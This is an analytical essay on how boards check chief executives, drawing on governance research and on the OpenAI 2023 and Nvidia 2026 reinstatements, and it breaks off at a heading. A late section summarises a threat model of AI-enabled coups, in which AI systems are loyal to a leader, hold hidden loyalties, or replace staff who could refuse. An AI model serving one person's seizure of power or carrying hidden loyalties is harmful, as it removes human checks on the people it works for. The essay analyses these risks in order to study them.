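For *CEO-Board Dynamics* (2019), Graham, Kim and Leary collected the names of directors and officers at companies on the New York and American stock exchanges from 1918 to 2011, many of them by hand from old investors' manuals. The data contain 87,734 yearly records and more than 16,000 chief executives. Because many companies appear under several chief executives, they could separate what happens inside one company from differences between companies.

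Independent directors made up 58% of the board under new chief executives and 51% under those who had served 25 years or more, a difference of about 0.3 percentage points a year. When Graham and colleagues followed the same companies over time, the decline was half as steep. At that rate, a board of ten would replace one independent director with an insider about every 70 years.

The decline in board independence occurred almost entirely under successful executives, as Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model predicts. Boards later became less independent under chief executives whose companies beat their industry in their first three years, but not under those whose companies lagged. Among executives who came from inside the company and stayed at least 13 years, independence fell by about 2.4 percentage points by the twelfth year, which is only a quarter of one seat on a ten-member board.

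After 2002 even this small decline vanished, because the new rules kept the share of independent directors high. But with each extra year in office, a chief executive became about 2.2 percentage points more likely to also chair the board, and this link grew stronger after 2002. Graham and colleagues think that executives who could not get a less independent board under the new rules may have become chair instead. The chair usually sets the agenda, so this could leave the chief executive about as free as before.

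One group of researchers found much more movement on boards than the other because they were measuring different things. Graham and colleagues found that companies generally replace an independent director with another independent director. In an ordinary year, about 0.75 independent directors leave, out of roughly six. If departures were random, about half of the original independent directors would be gone within five years, and the chief executive would have been in office when every replacement was chosen, but the proportion of independent directors would stay the same.

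Co-option measures when directors joined but not who chose them, so a high figure means less at a company where an outside body fills the board seats.

### Whether long service makes a chief executive safe

Changes in the board matter mainly if they make the chief executive harder to remove. In *Political Dynamics and the Circulation of Power*, Ocasio (1994) used chief executive succession at American industrial companies from 1960 to 1990 to test whether long service makes chief executives more secure or gives rivals time to organize against them.

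Ocasio found that the rate of succession rose during an executive's first ten years and then slowly declined. He also found that, when a company was in trouble, a change of chief executive was more likely if more of the company's own executives sat on the board. Inside directors understand the business and may want the top job, so they too may act as a check on a chief executive, although reformers usually regard outside directors as the main check.

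The slow decline after ten years does not prove that executives become entrenched. Suppose half of all new chief executives face a constant 5% risk of removal each year and the other half a constant 20%. The average risk starts at 12.5%. After ten years most of the higher-risk half have gone, and the average for those who remain is about 7%, although no individual has become safer. The rise in the first decade is harder to explain this way, because such sorting lowers the average from the start, though ordinary retirements may account for part of the rise.

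Graham and colleagues compared executives at the same company and found that once a chief executive had served more than nine years, share returns had little more than half as much influence on whether he left. Returns also mattered less if he chaired the board.

The company's performance seems to matter more than any of this. Del Sordo's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Structural Power in Corporate Governance*, examined dismissals at S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2021 and looked for conditions without which they hardly ever happen. Boards typically dismissed a chief executive only when the return to shareholders was in the bottom half of the range. Poor return on assets, which does not depend on the share price, had little bearing. So a board that removed a chief executive over safety or honesty while investors were making money would be doing something American boards rarely do.

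### A union with two parties, and 683 wikis

The best-known exception to Michels's argument about parties and unions is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two organised parties had competed for its offices for about half a century. Sitting officers often lost, and they accepted the result.

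Lipset and his co-authors interviewed members of the New York branch and studied the union's history to find out why. Leaders earned little more than skilled printers, so an officer who lost could return to the print shop without disgrace or poverty. In most unions, defeat meant going back to much worse work, so officials had a strong reason to make sure they never lost. Printers also spent much of their spare time together, partly because many of them worked nights, and in their clubs they could hear criticism of the leadership outside official channels. Local branches were older than the central union and guarded their independence.

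All three circumstances bear on Michels's reasons for expecting a few leaders to take over. But the researchers chose the union because it was unusual, so it can show only that his law has exceptions. Other unions held elections too, which suggests that rules were not the main reason this one was an exception. A chief executive of an AI company has much more to lose than a printer did.

Online communities that almost anyone can join are at the other extreme. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, tested Michels's law on 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write together, using complete records of each one's development. They concluded that the evidence supported Michels, because a small group of early members tended to consolidate power as these communities grew large and complex.

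One strength of the result is that it comes from hundreds of organisations, each followed over time, rather than a few famous ones. However, it concerns the growth of the organisation, not how long one leader has served. As in Michels, a group also emerges rather than a dominant executive. Volunteers who dislike a wiki's administrators can easily leave, so the people best placed to resist may have gone elsewhere.

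### Committees that set interest rates

The rate-setting committees of central banks are a closer match for a board deciding whether to release a model. They are small, their members are experts, and they vote on one important question at regular intervals. Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, sorts these committees by how they reach a decision.

In an individualistic committee, members vote for the interest rate they prefer, and the head can lose. Mervyn King, as governor of the Bank of England, lost a 5–4 vote in August 2005. In a genuinely collegial committee, members argue in private and then all support a common decision. Blinder saw the European Central Bank's committee this way. In an autocratically collegial committee, the chair more or less decides, and the others go along because he has persuaded them or because they defer to him. Blinder's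 example was the Federal Reserve under Alan Greenspan.

Blinder and John Morgan tested whether committees need a leader. Students in their experiments steered a simulated economy by setting its interest rate, without being told when a change called for a response. In the first study, published in 2005, groups made better decisions than individuals and took no longer to reach them. In the second, from 2008, groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one.

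This finding is at odds with Hamilton's view that adding members makes a group slower. But students who meet for an afternoon have no careers at stake and nobody to appoint, so the experiments cannot show whether power moves towards a leader. They show only that a group can manage without a leader on a task where everybody sees the same data and wants the same result.

A committee's chair can have much more than an equal say. *Committee Decisions on Monetary Policy* (2005), by Henry Chappell, Rob Roy McGregor and Todd Vermilyea, uses the Federal Reserve's meeting records to work out which interest rate each member wanted. It estimates that Arthur Burns, chair from 1970 to 1978, had a little under half of the total influence on the outcome, whereas twelve members with equal influence would have had about 8% each. Burns still could not ignore the other members. The estimate covers his chairmanship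 as a whole, so it does not show whether his influence grew.

Voting records show little of a leader's power over a committee. Ellen Meade (2005), in *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus*, read the transcripts of the committee's meetings between 1989 and 1997, when Greenspan was chair. Members formally dissented about 7.5% of the time but disagreed with his proposal in discussion about 30% of the time, so most of those who disagreed still voted with him. Counting only dissents would greatly understate how much members disagreed with him, and perhaps also how often he got his way despite their disagreement.

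In 1993 the members learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their meetings and would publish them after a delay. Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) used software to analyse the language of the meetings and found that less experienced members conformed more after the change but also prepared better. The researchers judged that the improvement in preparation mattered more. For boards, this complicates the idea that regular meetings with good records keep a leader in check. Members need to see what the leader is doing, but they may speak more freely when their discussions are hidden from outsiders.

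Committee members do not always dissent less as their chair's tenure grows. In December 2025, when Jerome Powell had chaired the Federal Reserve for almost eight years, three members of its rate-setting committee voted against a decision to cut interest rates, the first time since 2019 that three had dissented. Two wanted no cut, and the third, Stephen Miran, whom the president had put on the committee only that September, wanted a larger one. The chair does not choose the committee's members, which probably helps preserve dissent more than the voting rules do.

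### What changes when the leader leaves

Only some of these studies follow leaders through their time in office. The others compare organisations, or measure influence without testing whether it grew.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Change during one leader's tenure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shivdasani and Yermack | Companies where the chief executive did or did not help choose directors | Not measured |
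| Coles and colleagues | Boards at different points in a chief executive's tenure | Co-option rises; formal independence stays level |
| Graham and colleagues | The same companies over decades | Independence falls slightly, but not after 2002; more chief executives become chair |
| Ocasio | Chief executives by years in office | Rate of succession rises for ten years, then slowly falls |
| Lipset, Trow and Coleman | One union over its history | Officers kept losing elections |
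| Shaw and Hill | The same wikis as they grew | Not measured; the trend follows growth |
| Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea | Members of one committee under one chair | Not measured |

Co-option is zero by definition on a new chief executive's first day, because every director was there before him. But Graham and colleagues found that roughly a third of the board changes in the year a new chief executive arrives. Some of the new directors may owe their seats to him, so co-option could already be substantial a year later.

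When a new CEO comes from inside the company, the share of independent directors rises by about 0.6 percentage points, equal to roughly four years of the usual decline. Directors may not yet know how good the new CEO is and want to watch him more closely. The rise may also occur because insiders who hoped for the job leave the board when passed over. When Graham and colleagues excluded such candidates, the rise shrank or disappeared under one method and remained under another.

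Board independence instead falls by 2.8 points when a chief executive arrives from another company, and takes about six years to recover. Graham and colleagues suggest that a newcomer needs directors who know the business. A board that hires an outsider to break with a dominant predecessor may therefore have fewer independent directors to supervise the new chief executive in the first years.

Companies in the data changed chief executive in about 12% of years, or roughly once every eight or nine years. At an ordinary company, power therefore has less than a decade to shift toward the chief executive before a new one takes over. It has much longer if a founder stays for 20 years.

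Deaths in office give some idea of the value of interrupting a leader's tenure. Graham and colleagues studied 336 cases between 1950 and 2011 in which a chief executive died or fell seriously ill. Share prices did about three percentage points better when the departing executive had been powerful, meaning that he had served a long time, chaired the board or founded the company. Investors apparently thought that some of these companies would be better off without a leader whom the board would not have removed. Because investors were judging shareholder value, their reaction doesn't show whether those boards were good at preventing harm to anyone else.

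Board independence also tends to persist when the chief executive changes. Among the quarter of companies with the least independent boards, 58% were still in that quarter ten years later, by which time many had changed chief executive. A board's independence when the company first appeared in the data explained 38% of the differences in independence between companies ten years later and 28% after twenty years, far more than the researchers could attribute to the chief executive's length of service.

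## Whether a board can make a chief executive's departure last: OpenAI in 2023, Nvidia in 2026

Two of the best-known chief executive departures in the AI industry lasted less than two weeks, although such departures are nearly always final and researchers who count them usually treat them that way. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, which designs the chips that most large AI models run on, and the board that had accepted his resignation reinstated him eleven days later. Both boards had the formal authority to refuse, and neither man had enough votes to overrule his board.

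### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Its directors owed their duty to the mission of building AI that benefits humanity, and investors had no vote. Three of the nine directors left that year and nobody replaced them. The remaining six included Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both the company's president and the board's chair. The other four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

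Those four voted to dismiss Altman on Friday 17 November. On a full board of nine they would have needed a fifth vote, so the vacancies made the dismissal possible. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he left the company the same day. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no examples. It made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13bn to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

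On Saturday investors began pressing for Altman's return, and a senior executive told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or safety. Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

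By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not get everything he wanted, since neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat at first, and he accepted an independent review of the events.

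Microsoft's offer probably did more than the investors' phone calls, because it made the staff's threat to leave believable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee's shares are worth 10 to her if OpenAI survives and 1 if it collapses, and that an ordinary job elsewhere is worth 3. She should stay if she thinks the company has more than a 22% chance of surviving. If Microsoft offers her a job worth 7, she should stay only if she puts that chance above 67%. Her estimate depends on how many colleagues she expects to leave, so a letter with 700 names gives each signatory another reason to go. Employees had also been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86bn, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

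But employees risked very little by signing the letter, and nobody had to carry out the threat to quit. Some would surely have stayed. The directors could not find out how many without endangering the company.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, though Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute the cause. According to the summary, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him. They had moved on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI released the summary.

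### What witnesses said under oath

Several of these people testified under oath in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. According to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. At the board's request, he compiled a 52-page document on what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", including setting executives against one another.

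The directors had prepared their case against Altman for months but had hardly prepared for the aftermath. Sutskever avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to take in Altman and his colleagues. The remaining directors talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but the idea did not excite Sutskever. He later described signing the staff letter as a "Hail Mary" to save the company from being "destroyed", according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*.

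Murati's testimony is more revealing because she shared many of the directors' complaints and still opposed what they did. She said Altman told different people opposite things and undermined her in her job. She still wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Someone in her position could want Altman back without admiring him if she thought losing him would do more damage than keeping him.

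Testimony from OpenAI's former CTO also weakened the review's distinction between trust and safety. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*, reports her testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered no. If that is right, the directors' worry about candour was partly about whether safety checks were happening. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it.

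Altman's own account supports the pessimists about shared power. He said he had doubted Musk's promise to give up control of OpenAI over time because, in his experience, leaders of successful start-ups rarely give it up (Gold and Delouya, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026).

None of these witnesses is neutral. Musk owns a rival AI company, and Murati and Sutskever have each founded one. Sutskever also valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7bn, which gave him a reason not to harm it. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the case was about the company's change of structure and did not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

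### Eleven days at Nvidia

Nvidia is a useful comparison because its directors said publicly that Huang would not return, and then brought him back. Huang resigned rather than being dismissed, and his departure had nothing to do with AI safety. Shareholders elect Nvidia's board, and no trust or non-profit sits above it.

On 8 November 2026, Nvidia's board opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). Two days later, the board's independent members announced that they had hired lawyers. The reports concerned a personal relationship between Huang and a former executive of an Nvidia customer that the US government is investigating over chip smuggling. The attorney general said the Justice Department had not concluded that the former executive was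 a spy.

The directors met to discuss removing Huang, according to one unnamed person cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation*. He resigned before any removal. Nvidia (2026) gave no reason when it announced his resignation. It named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive and made Harvey Jones the first chair in the board's history.

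Jones opened Nvidia's earnings call on 17 November by saying that Huang had resigned after disclosing personal behaviour that was inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. He said the board had accepted the resignation unanimously and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's board chair says the company is not considering reinstating Jensen Huang*. Huang had offered to come back hours earlier. The next day Jones told employees that the board had accepted the resignation because of a "lack of candour", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang*. By then the board had hired a search firm to find a successor.

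Several groups wanted Huang back. Two technology investors, Brad Gerstner and Gavin Baker, had asked the directors to keep open the possibility of his return. Their firms held about $2.13bn of Nvidia shares, roughly 0.05% of a company worth about $4 trillion, so their influence did not come from votes. An open letter had about 198,000 signatures by 18 November, including some 10,000 from people who said they worked at Nvidia, according to Mint's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan*. The shares fell almost 14% on 20 November alone.

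Huang's allies also lobbied the White House. One of them arranged a 45-minute call between Huang and Vice-President JD Vance, according to The Irish Times' *How Donald Trump was lobbied to bring back Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). President Trump and Vance then spent the weekend trying to convince the directors that Huang posed no risk to national security. The administration looked for assurances that might help the board reconsider, namely that the government did not see Huang as a threat and that he did not face criminal charges. Trump joined a board meeting by phone to argue for Huang, according to a Semafor report cited in Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (2026). Kress, who was running the company, did not know about the talks.

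The board then voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Nvidia said the directors were now satisfied with his candour and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident that his return posed no national security risk.

Nvidia's regulatory filings date the board's decisions to 11 and 22 November, but the company announced them on the 12th and 23rd, so accounts differ by a day on both dates. Some reports describe a reversal within six days, counting from Jones's statement on the earnings call.

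Huang had run Nvidia for all of its 33 years, so all ten directors who voted had joined while he was chief executive. The Korea Times' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* lists three who had served since 1993 and a fourth since 1997. The board still let him go and kept to its decision for about ten days, although research on co-opted boards might suggest it never would, especially in a quarter when revenue had doubled. The board was probably weaker than it should have been, but a lack of will to act against Huang does not fully explain his reinstatement.

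### Who controls what the company needs

The organisation theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that organisations yield to whoever supplies the resources they cannot do without. A supplier has more power if the organisation badly needs the resource, the supplier can freely grant or withhold it, and there are few other suppliers.

The economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales applied a related idea inside companies in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998). Economists had mostly traced power to ownership, because an owner can keep others from using a machine or a building. Rajan and Zingales added "access", the ability to use or work with a critical resource, which may be a machine, an idea or a person. An engineer with access to a company's most valuable project acquires skills that the company comes to need. Because the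 company can't stop her from resigning, she gains power over it without owning any of it.

Together, these arguments suggest that a board can make a dismissal last only if enough of the people who control critical staff, money or official permission accept it. The board's legal right to dismiss stays the same, but the consequences of using it vary in severity.

At OpenAI, the directors had four votes, but the company depended on researchers and engineers whom it could not replace within months. These employees were free to leave, and Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's computing power, was ready to hire all of them together.

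At Nvidia the staff mattered less. The company had about 36,000 employees in early 2025, so the 10,000 who signed were probably well under a third of the workforce, and they asked for Huang's return without any reported threat to leave in large numbers. The bigger pressure was the loss of about $2.7 trillion in market value between the company's peak on 6 October and 20 November, though part of that reflected investors' worries about heavy spending on data centres and the result of the midterm elections. When Huang came back, the company gained nearly $1 trillion in a day. In Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, that gain is roughly the gap between the present chief executive and the best replacement, and few directors have ever faced one so large.

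The third resource was government permission. Nvidia needs licences to sell advanced chips to China, and Trump had loosened the controls in late 2025 after Huang lobbied him. Trump told CNBC that the board had done "what we wanted to do", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers*. Trump likes to take credit, so his word alone is weak evidence, but people familiar with the talks also told the Financial Times that his intervention was decisive. The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* likewise gives him more credit than the shareholders or the employees. No published account describes a threat, but a company whose sales depend on the government's goodwill may give way without one.

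### Uber, where the founder stayed out

Travis Kalanick, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, resigned as its chief executive in 2017 and never got the job back. That February, a former engineer had published an account of sexual harassment at the company. Uber hired outside lawyers to investigate, and in June its directors unanimously adopted the lawyers' recommendations. Kalanick took leave. A week later, five large investors led by the venture capital firm Benchmark demanded his resignation in a letter, and he agreed within hours.

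Kalanick had more formal power than Altman or Huang. He held a large block of votes, kept his seat on the board and could fill two other seats. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition asking for him back, and friends said he hoped to return. In August Benchmark sued him over the extra seats, and later that month the board hired Dara Khosrowshahi, the head of the travel company Expedia, as chief executive. In September Kalanick filled the two seats without consulting the other directors. The board responded by backing a plan that would end super-voting shares as part of an investment by the Japanese group SoftBank. Kalanick left the board at the end of 2019.

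The outside-power explanation fits this case well. Uber was losing billions of dollars a year and needed new capital, and the people who could supply it wanted Kalanick gone. His supporters among the staff were a small minority, and no rival employer was offering to hire them as a group. Uber's drivers had no particular attachment to him.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 | Uber, 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
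| People | Nearly all staff threatened to leave | Some staff petitioned for his return | A minority petitioned for his return |
| Money | Investors and Microsoft backed him | Shares fell, and some investors wanted him back | The largest investors forced him out |
| Permission | Played no part | The president pressed for his return | Played no part |
| Outcome | Returned within five days | Returned after eleven days | Stayed out |

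Three cases cannot establish a rule, and this explanation is easy to fit to any outcome, because somebody on the winning side can always be found who controlled something important. If Huang had stayed out, a writer could have pointed to the customers, the export regulators or the members of Congress who distrusted him. The explanation is of much use only if people can tell beforehand which resource will decide the outcome. They could have done so at OpenAI, where anyone could see that the company's value lay mostly in a few hundred people. But hardly anybody would have named the president of the United States a month before the outcome at Nvidia.

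### Whether the boards simply acted badly

Many observers attributed these events to incompetent directors rather than to any deeper pattern. On this view, a better board would have made the same decision and kept to it.

When OpenAI's directors removed Altman in 2023, they surprised their largest partner, Microsoft, gave the staff no examples of what he had done, and went through two interim chief executives in three days. Murati, their own choice as interim leader, was asking them to explain themselves. If they had shown the evidence to her, Nadella and the senior researchers a month earlier, they might have won some of them over. They might also have lost the chance to act, because Altman would probably have heard about it and could have tried to persuade one of the four directors who went on to remove him. Directors in that position have to choose between keeping their plans secret and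 building support, and it isn't obvious that OpenAI's directors chose wrongly given what they knew.

Nvidia's board followed better procedures than OpenAI's. It hired independent lawyers, appointed an interim leader who knew the company, engaged a search firm and spoke through one chair. The company had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8bn. The chief executive's departure still lasted less than two weeks, which suggests that better procedures would not have been enough at OpenAI.

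Nvidia's directors began failing long before November. They had no successor ready, although choosing one is among a board's main duties, and Huang later told the Senate that the company had no system for naming one. The two readings support each other on this point. A board that lets one person become irreplaceable gives power to anyone who can offer or withhold that person. When the board later wants to use its authority, even competent directors can't make up for the lack of a successor.

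Governance scholars harshly criticised the reversal. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard pointed out that the board never explained how it had become satisfied with Huang's credibility. The government's assurance covered national security, but the directors had complained about candour, and the president could not vouch for what Huang had or hadn't told them. Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, said the directors should resign.

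Nvidia's directors do have a defence, because they work for the shareholders, most of whom gained a great deal when Huang returned. A board that changes its mind after learning how much a departure costs may be doing its job. OpenAI's directors could not use this defence so easily in 2023, because their duty was to a mission, not to investors. Toner and her colleagues could have let the company collapse and argued that the mission required it, but Sutskever, who believed in the mission as much as anyone there, did not want that.

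Reversals like these also affect the next dispute. In Svolik's model of dictatorship, a leader who survives a challenge is harder to challenge again. At OpenAI, three of the four directors who had voted against Altman were gone within days, and the company has since rewritten its rules on who appoints and removes directors. At Nvidia the directors kept their seats, but a person familiar with the company's leadership told Bloomberg that they could be vulnerable if Huang retaliated. Nvidia first said that its new chief compliance officer would report to a board committee. A week later it said the officer would report to both the chief executive and the board, according to IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* (2026).

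Nvidia's board may yet recover some authority. Senators questioned Huang harshly on 3 December, and the next day Nvidia disclosed that its board was investigating whether his conduct had broken US law, according to The Straits Times' *Lawyers suing Nvidia seize 'gold mine' in Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. In the newspaper's *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test*, a business professor calls Huang's dismissal the most likely outcome, while an investment analyst sees very little chance of it before the investigation ends.

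Trump still backs Huang, but he said on 4 December that he had told Republicans in Congress to do what they wanted. One of his advisers said the decision was ultimately the board's. That decision will be a fair test of the outside-power explanation. If the directors remove Huang after the president steps back, the explanation will look stronger, though any damaging findings from the investigation would be an obvious alternative cause. If they keep him despite such findings and without pressure from Washington, the critics who call them his allies will have the better case.

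### When AI systems do the staff's work

The letter at OpenAI worked because the company was nearly worthless without its employees. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do those employees' jobs. If they succeed, employees' threats to leave will do the company less harm, whether they support the chief executive or the board.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, discusses a much larger version of this problem. It argues that people who seize or abuse power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, officials and ordinary workers, who can refuse, and that advanced AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. Its main concerns are AI systems that are loyal to an institution's leader rather than to its rules, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems. It recommends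 that AI developers and governments agree on rules for what the systems may help with, check that the systems follow them, and avoid limiting access to a few people.

Their argument concerns countries more than companies, and it is a forecast about systems that may not arrive soon or work as they expect. But the mechanism applies quite directly to companies. An employee who refuses to skip a safety test is a small check on a chief executive, which a system that follows his instructions would not provide.

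This check may disappear suddenly. Suppose an AI company's work consists of ten equally large tasks, AI systems do eight of them, and 95% of the staff leave. If each task contributes separately to output, the company loses only 19% of its output. If every product needs all ten tasks, it loses 95%, as it would have before it automated anything. In that case, staff could keep most of their leverage until the last few tasks are automated, and then lose it quickly. Real companies probably fall between these two cases.

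Before that point, the number of indispensable employees would shrink. For 700 employees, threatening to quit together takes a letter, a weekend and a good deal of courage. Twenty indispensable people could agree to do it in an evening, but a chief executive could also win them over far more easily than 700, by paying them well or choosing them for loyalty in the first place.

In 2023 OpenAI's staff used their leverage to restore Altman as chief executive rather than to restrain him. If AI systems had been doing most of the work, the directors might have been able to keep him out, because he could not have taken the workforce with him. A board could therefore become stronger as staff lose leverage, provided that it controls the AI systems. In Rajan and Zingales's terms, the critical resource would be the AI systems and the computers they run on, and power would go to whoever has access to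 them and can withdraw it from others. A board that dismissed a chief executive would need to know that the systems would stop taking his orders the same day.

Boards would also lose a source of information. Sutskever and Murati knew what Altman had told different people because they worked beside him, and the directors received Sutskever's document because he chose to write it. An AI system's record could be more complete than any executive's memory, but the directors would need access to it, and someone would have to make sure that nobody had edited it first.

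*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a committee of company executives and government officials that oversees AI systems. Its two endings, one much worse than the other, diverge at the committee's close vote on whether to slow down. The scenario vividly depicts a small group making an irreversible decision with little involvement from a company's staff. But the votes are invented, so they are not evidence of how a real committee would behave.

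## Who can overrule whom at OpenAI and Anthropic

Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have each repeatedly changed the rules on who can overrule the chief executive, and not always in his favour. OpenAI's changes strengthened outside control over safety and weakened it over business. At Anthropic, an outside trust gradually gained the right to elect most of the board, and then the founders took a majority of the ordinary shareholder votes as the company went public.

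### OpenAI's safety committee, with Altman and without him

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, two weeks after both leaders of the company's long-term safety research had resigned. Its four members were Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Bret Taylor, who chaired both the committee and the board. They had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and advise the full board. Altman was therefore assessing safeguards he was responsible for, and would then receive the committee's advice as a director.

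Sam Altman and Bret Taylor left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the committee gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. A board resolution dated 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's full powers, but OpenAI had not published it two years later.

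This took power from the chief executive, but not very securely. A board can usually dissolve a committee as easily as it creates one, and Altman still sat on the board.

### What the non-profit gave up in 2025

Until October 2025, OpenAI's non-profit had full control of the commercial arm. In December 2024 the company proposed a change that would have left the non-profit holding shares and running charitable programmes, with no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to object to a restructuring.

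Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes what the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, lost in the change. It was written by a former OpenAI employee and several legal and policy advocates who had opposed the plan. The non-profit lost its control over ordinary business decisions and its right to govern artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology no longer excludes such systems. The exclusion had allowed the non-profit to keep them off the market altogether.

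The Foundation kept much more power over safety. When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. The Foundation may see OpenAI's research and models and speak to its employees. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change the mission or to weaken the special shares that carry the power to appoint directors, and the attorneys general must receive 21 days' notice of such a change.

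The shared body has lost control of commercial strategy but kept control of safety, roughly as one would expect from Weber's argument about speed and thoroughness. Its safety powers are also harder to remove than they were in 2024, because OpenAI would have to persuade two states to release it from an agreement.

One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock-market listing, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner, and its critics want it to confirm beforehand that the Foundation will keep its powers.

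### Removing a director at OpenAI

Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but it can also remove them. Shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote under the company's certificate of incorporation, which Not For Private Gain cites. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board this way in any twelve months. Some accounts say that only the Foundation can remove directors.

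The OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If it opposed removing a director, the other shareholders would need two-thirds of all votes, or about 90% of the shares the Foundation did not own. If new share sales cut its stake to 15%, they would need about 78% of the rest. Even then they could not choose the replacement, so the Foundation could appoint someone with the same views. The shareholders' power is therefore mostly a warning to individual directors, though it could still matter to one who dislikes public fights.

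A bigger weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. If the directors as a group refuse to restrain Altman, the Foundation's right to replace the company's directors does little, because they would have to replace themselves. Not For Private Gain suggests that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company, their power over appointments mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

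One or two directors who sit on only one of the boards can still decide a vote. If eight people sat on both boards and split four to four over removing a colleague, the company's board would deadlock, but Kolter would cast the deciding vote on the Foundation's board.

The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to find a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer, joined both boards in July. The appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, followed in September. He led work on aligning language models at OpenAI until 2021 and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so he is well qualified to question safety reports. He meets the requirement only if he sits on the Foundation's board and not on the company's.

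### How many votes it takes to dismiss Altman

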